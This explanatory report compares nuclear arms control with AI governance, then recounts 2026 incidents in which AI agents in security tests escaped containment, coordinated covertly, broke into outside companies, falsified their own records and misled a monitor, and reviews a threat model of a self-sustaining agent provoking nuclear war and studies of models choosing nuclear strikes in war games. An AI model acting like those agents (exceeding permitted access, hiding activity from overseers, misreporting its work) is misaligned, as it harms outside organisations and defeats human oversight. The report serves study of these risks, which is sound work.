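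Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, and the developer's safety training offers little protection. Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on data they choose). At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months, so an ability that appears first in a closed model may stay exclusive for less than a year.

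Both shortcuts depend on someone having trained a strong model first. If every developer capable of exceeding a limit kept to it, there would be no stronger model to imitate or download. Better methods would still make the limit less effective over time, but more slowly. A single developer that ignored the limit could make it ineffective for everyone else. Nuclear suppliers have never had that effect, because A. Q. Khan's customers still had to build and run their own centrifuges.

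### No equivalent of a nuclear test

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 without announcing it. British and American aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive particles from the explosion, so the US government soon had physical evidence. Some officials still did not believe it, and Panda reports that President Truman apparently had doubts well after 1949.

Developing AI does not release particles that other countries can collect, as a nuclear test can. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Rehman (2025) considers the arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field of thought. He expects that neither American nor Chinese intelligence agencies will be able to tell when the other country has reached it, and he thinks people may take time to recognise it even in their own country. Panda adds that AI may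 never have a "Hiroshima moment". Its effects could spread over years as companies and armies adopt it, as happened with electricity.

There is also no agreed amount of compute that corresponds to the IAEA's "significant quantity". Physicists can estimate fairly well how much plutonium a bomb needs before anyone builds one, but nobody can work out in the same way how many operations it takes to produce a dangerous model, because that also depends on the data and methods used.

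The lack of a sharp threshold is a serious weakness of compute limits, though not a fatal one. The 20% line for uranium enrichment is also partly a convention, and inspectors have used it for decades. States could agree on an equally arbitrary line for compute, provided they also agreed on how to move it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a bomb transforms a state's position as soon as it has one, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, the lack of a sharp threshold is also an advantage, because a state that cheats a little on a compute limit gains only a little, and its rivals can tolerate some uncertainty. The essay acknowledges that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead.

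### Agents can respond to the rules

Uranium has the same mass and radioactivity whether or not an inspector is present, although its owners may lie about it. An AI agent, by contrast, pursues a goal, and rules are among the obstacles it has to deal with. It may get around a rule in a way its developers did not foresee, or behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

This weakens inspection by sampling. Random checks work on uranium cylinders because a cylinder's contents do not change when an inspector selects it. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, 500 tests have a 99% chance of catching it. If it recognises nine out of ten tests and follows the rule in those, the chance falls to 39%, and if it does so in every test, the chance is zero however many tests are run.

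Rehman sees a basic difference in what has to be controlled. Nuclear security is essentially about controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Agents have already broken out of the limits set for them, in tests and in real systems.

Controls that depend on how an agent behaves, such as a release test or an instruction to stay inside one computer, need backing from barriers that the agent cannot change. A ban on exporting chips to a country is less exposed to this problem, because it works equally well whatever kind of model the chips would have run.

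### How far the comparison holds

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the fullest case for learning from nuclear inspections. It examines what might stop states from accepting checks on large-scale AI training, such as fear of exposing secrets, cost, and the lack of legal precedent, and finds that nuclear inspectors usually had to overcome obstacles as hard as these. For example, nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy sites were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The strongest inspection systems have no known major failure, although weaker predecessors missed secret programmes such as Iraq's.

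Baker says engineers would first have to develop ways to check a chip's use without revealing its owner's data, and governments would have to start with a modest system that they could expand. His argument covers training on thousands of specialised chips, and he warns that ordinary chips must not provide a loophole. If a few dozen chips can now do what took tens of thousands when he wrote, checks on large data centres will miss much of what they could have caught then, though they would still cover the most advanced models.

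The AI Frontiers essay argues that AI has no input that can be controlled the way nuclear exports are. It compares nuclear export controls to a cartel, which needs to supply something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips do not meet that condition, according to the essay, because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. This seems too strong, since a handful of suppliers control the best chips today and nuclear technology also leaked, through Khan's network. The objection is a reason to expect chip controls to work only for a limited time, but it does not show that they are useless in the meantime.

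Private ownership also limits the nuclear comparison, but does not refute it. Governments monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, while companies build nearly all advanced AI. According to Klyman and Piliero, firms produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. However, Baker notes that nuclear inspections already cover many private energy companies.

The breadth of AI's uses is a bigger problem. A state can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so it can renounce those dangerous steps and keep most of the benefits of nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero see no such division in AI, because a system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. This objection does not rule out controls on chips, but it means that a bargain offering every state the peaceful uses of nuclear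 technology cannot simply be copied for AI.

The nuclear comparison fails completely once a model's weights are released. Gibbons quotes *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that finds "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing such a capability to the public. She adds that the harm then comes from what users do with the model, whereas a nuclear launch does its damage directly. Safeguards that track material as it moves can't work once anyone can download the file. The comparison also fails for running agents, because nuclear safeguards were never designed for a material that reacts to them.

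Daley considers the nuclear record useful for methods, such as deciding how much access an inspector needs and what secrets that access reveals. He doubts that it explains why rivals would agree to restraint. Some nuclear treaties depended partly on each side accepting that the other was its equal and could destroy it. That condition is missing in a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly, and the leader would have little reason to let anyone monitor its work.

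In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic regulation is a practical place to start because chips are concentrated in a few countries. By Klyman and Piliero's count, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute for building advanced models, so the two governments could regulate most of it under their own laws without first reaching an agreement with each other.

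## AI agents that exceed their instructions

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, although nobody had told them to. The break-ins happened during security tests, in which a developer asks a model to attack a practice target. They are the best evidence so far of how an agent with a permitted task comes to do harm that nobody ordered. Controls on chips would not have prevented them, because such controls would have let these companies keep working.

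### From a test to a break-in

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to break into a particular computer and find a piece of text, the flag, that the testers have hidden there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case, which began with a set of 898 such exercises called ExploitGym.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, some of which may have no solution. The agents seldom gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and meant them to work separately, but they found flaws in an internal service they all used, and used it to reach the internet and leave one another messages. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 22% of the set but 93% of those the agents discussed.

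The agents then looked for outside help, and on 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed online. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few days, agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Most of them had already worked out the right flags by cheating, but they continued on the assumption that OpenAI's marking program would also check how they had found the flags. It did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

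An agent left the earliest known note for other agents on 12 May, during training. Late that month, a team at OpenAI noticed such messages, along with forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related breakdown in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Staff unintentionally wiped the messages when they rebuilt the service. They then restarted the tests, and the agents had a new message board the same day.

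A security alert exposed them on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and eight days after agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company already had software that checks models' written reasoning for misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

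The agents at the other companies had no barrier to get round. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini had the same unintended access in May. The testers had invented a company to attack and given it the name of a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found publicly available login details in two others, then stopped when it identified the companies as real. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also traces Meta's case to a testing partner's error.

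The evidence is narrower than the number of companies involved suggests. One outside firm, Irregular, ran both Anthropic's and Google's tests, and it told Axios that the same security faults had led to incidents at other developers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

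| Developer or tester | Internet access | Damage | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own systems | Security alert, eight days after the first code ran at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic (four cases) | Open by mistake | Break-ins at several organisations, some records deleted | Reviews of old tests, up to seven months later |
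| Google (three companies) | Open by mistake | Break-ins | Notice from the testing firm, about two months later |
| Meta (one company) | Open by mistake | Break-in | Company announcement in August |
| AISI | Allowed | Attempted attacks, no known lasting harm | Security alert, within three days |

### Why the agents carried on

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents mainly to how the evaluations were set up. The company had told its models that everything around them was a simulation, and they seemed to have believed it. After a longer investigation, Anthropic changed its mind and named two faults in the models themselves: *biased reasoning*, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to pursue the task even when that could do harm.

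The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it saw was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

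Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the test and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but it did so badly when the correct interpretation would have meant stopping.

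Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often. Clearer instructions might have prevented that break-in but would probably have done less to stop Mythos 5.

In July Anthropic found it somewhat reassuring that its newest model, an internal one, had stopped an attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but the same model continued the attack in most re-runs.

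Anthropic also built a copy of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had stated the same during the real attack, so the 30% is hard to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which would have missed the incident because it treated the situation as if nothing real was at stake.

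Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four cases and no attempt to hide evidence, but OpenAI's agents coordinated on a large scale. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others deliberately ruined their own chances in the test to gather information for the group.

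Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes an agent that paused to consider whether it had permission, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, and some took destructive action to stop others from moving private data.

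At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small, easily noticed falsifications meant to fool the marking program. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. This is reassuring about their motives, but a falsified record could mislead a human investigator just as well.

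The investigation involved only six days on site, covered little beyond the week of 7 to 13 July, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any removals that were important to their conclusions.

The contrast between the two companies may partly reflect what their agents had the opportunity to do. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent. In AISI's tests, several agents had access to the same public website, where one offered to collaborate and later agents reused the accounts it had left behind. The agent that attacked the software project edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions it recorded to Mythos 5, the model involved in Anthropic's worst incident.

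### How often does this happen?

Anthropic's first review found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, about 43 per million. Four of the six were repeats of one exercise against the same company, so there were three separate events. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the underlying rate of separate events is about 4 to 62 per million. The review also missed a batch of tests in which a fourth case was later found.

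Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. It found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. Other tests gave much higher rates.

| Setting | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 0.0000015% |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
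| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's copy of the exercise, newer models | not given as a count | about 30% |
| Anthropic's copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 | not given as a count | about 80% |

The definitions differ slightly, because AISI counted attempts and Anthropic's reviews counted successful break-ins. But most of the variation comes from the situations the agents were in. An agent that finds its flag quickly has no reason to look elsewhere, but if an exercise has no permitted solution, the agent can succeed only by breaking the rules.

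Anthropic's rate of 43 break-ins per million can't be applied to ordinary use, because the tests told the models to attack something, set no limits on where they could look, and omitted the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. At a hypothetical 100 million agent tasks a day, Anthropic's rate would mean 4,300 break-ins daily, and nothing like that has come to light.

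Ordinary use may also carry risks that the tests lacked, because customers deliberately give agents real accounts and open internet access. Agents have also misbehaved outside security tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites a May 2026 METR report on agents that four developers used for their own work. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents invented results or tried to cover their tracks. Break-ins may also go undetected, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything.

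### Are these "normal accidents"?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading indicator light, the operators thought the valve had closed, and they reduced the emergency water supply when the reactor needed more. Each fault was manageable on its own, but together they destroyed the reactor core.

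In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such disasters are inherent in systems that have both *complex interaction* and *tight coupling*. Interaction is complex when parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when each event quickly triggers the next, leaving little room to stop or improvise. Perrow called these accidents normal because the system's structure produces them, even if they are rare.

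The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested it against a more hopeful theory, which holds that organisations can run dangerous systems safely through backups, training and learning from mistakes. Nuclear weapons had never gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the hopeful theory. But Sagan found many near-accidents, including false nuclear alarms, and he found that organisations often explained their failures away.

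He also showed that a backup can create a new danger. During the Cold War, the United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its radar base at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack. In 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, the nuclear blast would have cut off contact with both the base and the bomber, just as a Soviet attack would have.

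OpenAI's case meets the condition of complex interaction. The agents exploited a service meant to let them obtain software without direct internet access, and it became their route to the internet and to one another. Unsolvable exercises, a very persistent model, a shared service and missing monitors each seemed tolerable alone. Staff treated the July breakdown as a security incident and closed one route the agents used, but they restarted the tests without understanding what the agents' messages and internet access meant for containment.

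The other companies' incidents fit the theory less well, because Perrow distinguished system accidents from simpler ones caused by the failure of one part. In these incidents, someone had left an internet connection open, and a check before the test could have found it.

Tight coupling is only partly present. Once agents had a working method of attack, hundreds took it up within hours, before any committee could have met. But OpenAI was free to stop the tests and had weeks to act on what its staff had seen. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its alert, whereas the operator of a damaged reactor cannot switch off its heat in the same way. Monitors and systems for halting runs can help developers make more use of the time they have to intervene.

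Agents also add a risk that Perrow's theory did not have to consider, because they can search for ways to defeat several safeguards together, while components such as valves cannot. Suppose a system has three independent barriers and a random fault has a 1% chance of getting past each one. Only one fault in a million would get past all three. But if an agent can try each barrier 200 times, with a 1% chance per try, and keep whatever access it gains, it has an 87% chance of getting past any given barrier and a 65% chance of getting past all three. Real attempts are not independent, but persistence clearly makes layered defences weaker than calculations based on random faults suggest.

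### Self-sustaining agents and catalytic war

A *catalytic* nuclear war is one that a third party sets off between two nuclear-armed states. Strategists have usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group. After the summer's incidents, Panda (2026) proposed in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that the third party could be an AI agent.

He has in mind an agent that earns or steals enough money to pay for its own computing. Its developer could not stop it by shutting down one data centre. The agent could help cause a war without aiming for one or touching any nuclear system. For example, if rival states A and B were competing to regulate advanced AI, and their efforts threatened the agent's computing, a crisis between them might be useful to it. The route from there to war has five steps.

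| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The agent supports itself | It can get money, rent chips, and keep running when people want it stopped |
| Its goal draws it into a dispute between A and B | A crisis would serve the goal, or the agent ignores the side effects of what it does |
| It causes a provocation | It can deceive experts, enter a communications network or hire people to act for it |
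| A blames B | A cannot trace the act in time, or thinks B controls the agent |
| The crisis becomes a nuclear war | Leaders are already close to fighting, and nobody halts the escalation |

Panda suggests several ways the agent might provoke a conflict, such as paying a militia to start fighting on a disputed border or sending one government forged messages from the other. In his most detailed example, the agent poses for a long time as an online analyst with an excellent record on B's missiles. During a crisis, it publishes fabricated evidence that B has moved warheads to a forward base. A's intelligence officers believe the evidence because the source has never been wrong, and A raises its readiness. Panda concedes that this assumes A has no equally capable agents of its own checking the evidence.

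The incidents of 2026 support some steps better than others. Mythos 5 tried and failed to find money for a phone number, which costs far less than a data centre, although one failure is weak evidence about later models. AISI's agent invented false identities to influence a real person, who was not fooled.

The evidence on blame is more troubling. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. In a military crisis, a four-day delay could be too long. An agent would not have to be self-sustaining to cause a mistake about blame. An ordinary one might enter a military network while looking for an answer to its task, and the victim might take the intrusion for an enemy's preparation to attack.

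A rogue agent adds most to the risk when crisis stability is already weak. In the earlier invented example, a state had to be 90% sure of an attack before striking first looked better than waiting, but only 10% sure if it could track its rival's submarines. A forged report that raised the state's suspicion from 5% to 20% would make striking first look better only if the state could track those submarines.

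The chance of the whole sequence is almost impossible to estimate. If each of the five steps had a 10% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Nobody has data that would show which figure is closer. Several agents might also make many attempts, which would raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

### What nuclear-scale harm would still require

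The victims in 2026 were mostly software companies, which lost data, login details and time. To kill on a nuclear scale, an agent would need access to something lethal. If it used a pathogen, people or machines would have to do the laboratory work and release it. An attack on power or water would have to disable many systems at once and keep them disabled while engineers tried to restore them. Causing a nuclear crisis would take less physical work because the weapons already exist, but people would still have to decide to use them.

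The agent would also have to keep running after people discovered it. All the test runs depended on chips that someone else controlled, and people could end the runs. OpenAI's agents went some way towards changing this on the day of the alert, when they gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. None of the investigations found that an agent had taken the further step of copying a model's weights to outside chips and running them there.

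The agents were trying to get test scores, and mass death would not have helped them. But some of them continued after recognising that they were doing wrong, so an agent might accept a much larger harm as a side effect. To cause that harm, it would have to complete many more steps than the 2026 attacks needed while people tried to stop it. Some agents refused, which is evidence that safety training has an effect, but hundreds of others carried on.

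OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and thinks it might be the last one. The evidence about the overall danger of models at that time is less alarming. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

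## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

If an AI agent provoked a nuclear crisis, people would still have to decide whether to fire, and they might ask a language model for advice. Researchers have put models into simulated crises to see what they would do or recommend. The results vary so widely that no single figure means much. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which appears in several of the experiments, chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers in one experiment and in at least 93% in another.

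### The first experiments

Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2024. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, each simulation had eight "nation agents" running on one of five models, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. The agents made military and foreign-policy decisions in scenarios that included invasions and cyberattacks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions remained more common, but most of the models occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 newer models, in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

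Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. The models were also poor at simulating particular kinds of people. The simulated teams' choices did not differ significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths".

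### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a longer contest in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One state had more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

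On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly signalled what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. Any action at or above nuclear signalling (announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration) carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident. An accident made the action one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

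The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. A side that chose it alone could win, so the rules left out the second strike that deters such an attack in reality.

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows the share of those games in which the model reached each level.

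| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and other press reports stated that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave the same percentage for signalling. Both figures come from Payne's paper, in which both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games and at least one side reached the level of tactical use in 20. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

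The count of 20 games may slightly overstate how many included a nuclear explosion. Payne includes every action at or above the tactical level, and two of those actions are threats to attack cities. He reports that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no nuclear strike followed in those games, the true figure would be 17 of 21, or 81%. The rate per move is far lower. The models acted at or above the tactical level in 28 of about 616 moves, or 5%, excluding the last turn of each game, when some of the heaviest attacks came.

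No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. Payne finds the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have left models able to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a concession gave the rival territory and earned nothing in return, and in several scenarios Payne told the models they would lose allies or standing if they backed down. But the rules can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.2 also made no concessions, even though it often held back when doing so was losing it the game.

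GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

The deadline games also had more frightening stories. In one, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. The mineral contest supports his view that deadlines matter, because neither state's survival was at stake. However, the side with more territory on the final turn took everything, so a player who was behind had little to lose.

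All-out nuclear war broke out in three games, all with deadlines. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario that rewarded striking first. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a campaign of tactical strikes, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities, so the 14% for GPT-5.2 in the table consists entirely of accidents. Claude began the first-strike scenario much more cautiously, by returning to its starting positions, because its information about the coming attack was only moderately reliable.

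Nuclear moves seldom made the other side back down. Rivals de-escalated after 25% of them, but that figure includes moves that were only signals. For moves at or above the tactical level, Payne reports 18% in one place and 14% in another. These results are weak evidence against deterrence between real states, because the simulation's rules rewarded whichever side escalated further.

### Single recommendations on 151 scenarios

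*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking for a single recommendation instead of playing out a crisis. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios. In 76, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis or war, and the others concern building, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries into each scenario and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

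The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their crisis answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. The lowest and highest rates both came from Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58%.

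The models' recommendations depended heavily on which country they were advising. They recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

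Repeating a question often changed the answer. On average, models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some repeats and a non-nuclear one in others. A model can be consistent without being cautious, since Gemini was both the most consistent and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

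Fixed options can also hide the answer a model would give without them. When the researchers re-ran a small sample of questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions. Only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed across all subjects had a nuclear element. In 14 of 24 answers on arms control, models rejected both "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" and proposed conditional cooperation instead. GLM and Gemini had declined to cooperate about 70% of the time in the main test, which probably overstates their opposition to arms control.

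### One decision in four languages

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised an invented state in the last round of a board game. The state had nuclear weapons ready to launch, its rival had none, and a launch would win the game at once. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times per language in each of three positions. The table shows how often four of the models launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

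| Model | Losing badly | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language. Japanese made a difference only to models that were already less likely to launch in English. Changing the language could also make a model launch more often. When its side was already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run, and a safety test in English alone would have missed this increase.

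Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. From a winning position, the model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The prompt was in English both times, so a faulty translation cannot explain the drop. Touchent suspects that Japanese text links nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, although no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Telling the model to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so almost any change to the prompt may matter as much as the choice of language.

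### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these experiments, so differences between models cannot explain the spread in its results.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for up to 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Advise on one move, with orders to win | 93% to 100% of answers |
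| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses of action | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from measuring strikes per game rather than per answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 moves between them. If each move independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. At 5% per move, about 80% would. Moves in a crisis are not independent, because one strike tends to make another more likely, but the rate per game will still nearly always be higher than the rate per answer.

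The goal the models are given probably matters more. Touchent's models had orders to win and a weapon that guaranteed victory with no downside. In Payne's simulation, severe actions improved a player's score. Jensen and colleagues set no victory condition, so a model lost nothing by recommending restraint.

The framing had a smaller effect when there was no score. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. GPT-5.2 then recommended nuclear action, mostly threats, only four percentage points more often. DeepSeek's rate rose by eight points, and five of the eight models showed no significant change. In Payne's games, where stories about survival came with deadlines and a score, GPT-5.2 went from rarely using nuclear weapons to always reaching the tactical level. Saying that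 a state's survival is in danger seems to affect the models much less than a scenario in which restraint means certain defeat.

The experiments produced conflicting results about which models are the most dangerous. Claude reached the tactical level most often in Payne's games and GPT-5.2 least often, but in Touchent's test GPT-5.2 nearly always launched and the Claude models were the most restrained. The experiments used different versions of Claude but the same GPT-5.2 model.

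### What people do in similar games

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same tests, so their figures cannot show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Older games with human players suggest that models might be. The political scientist Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), studied the records of Cold War wargames and found that American officials and strategists were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game.

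Ordinary people can be much less reluctant when asked a single question framed to favour a strike. In Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's survey *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. The way an experiment presents the decision evidently affects people's choices too.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people more directly, though without nuclear weapons. Groups of students at American universities had played four training exercises, including a Taiwan crisis and a dispute over Greenland. Six models, including GPT-5.2, then received the same briefings and lists of actions. They made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Students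 and models both moved to more severe actions in the second round, and the students were in the middle of the range.

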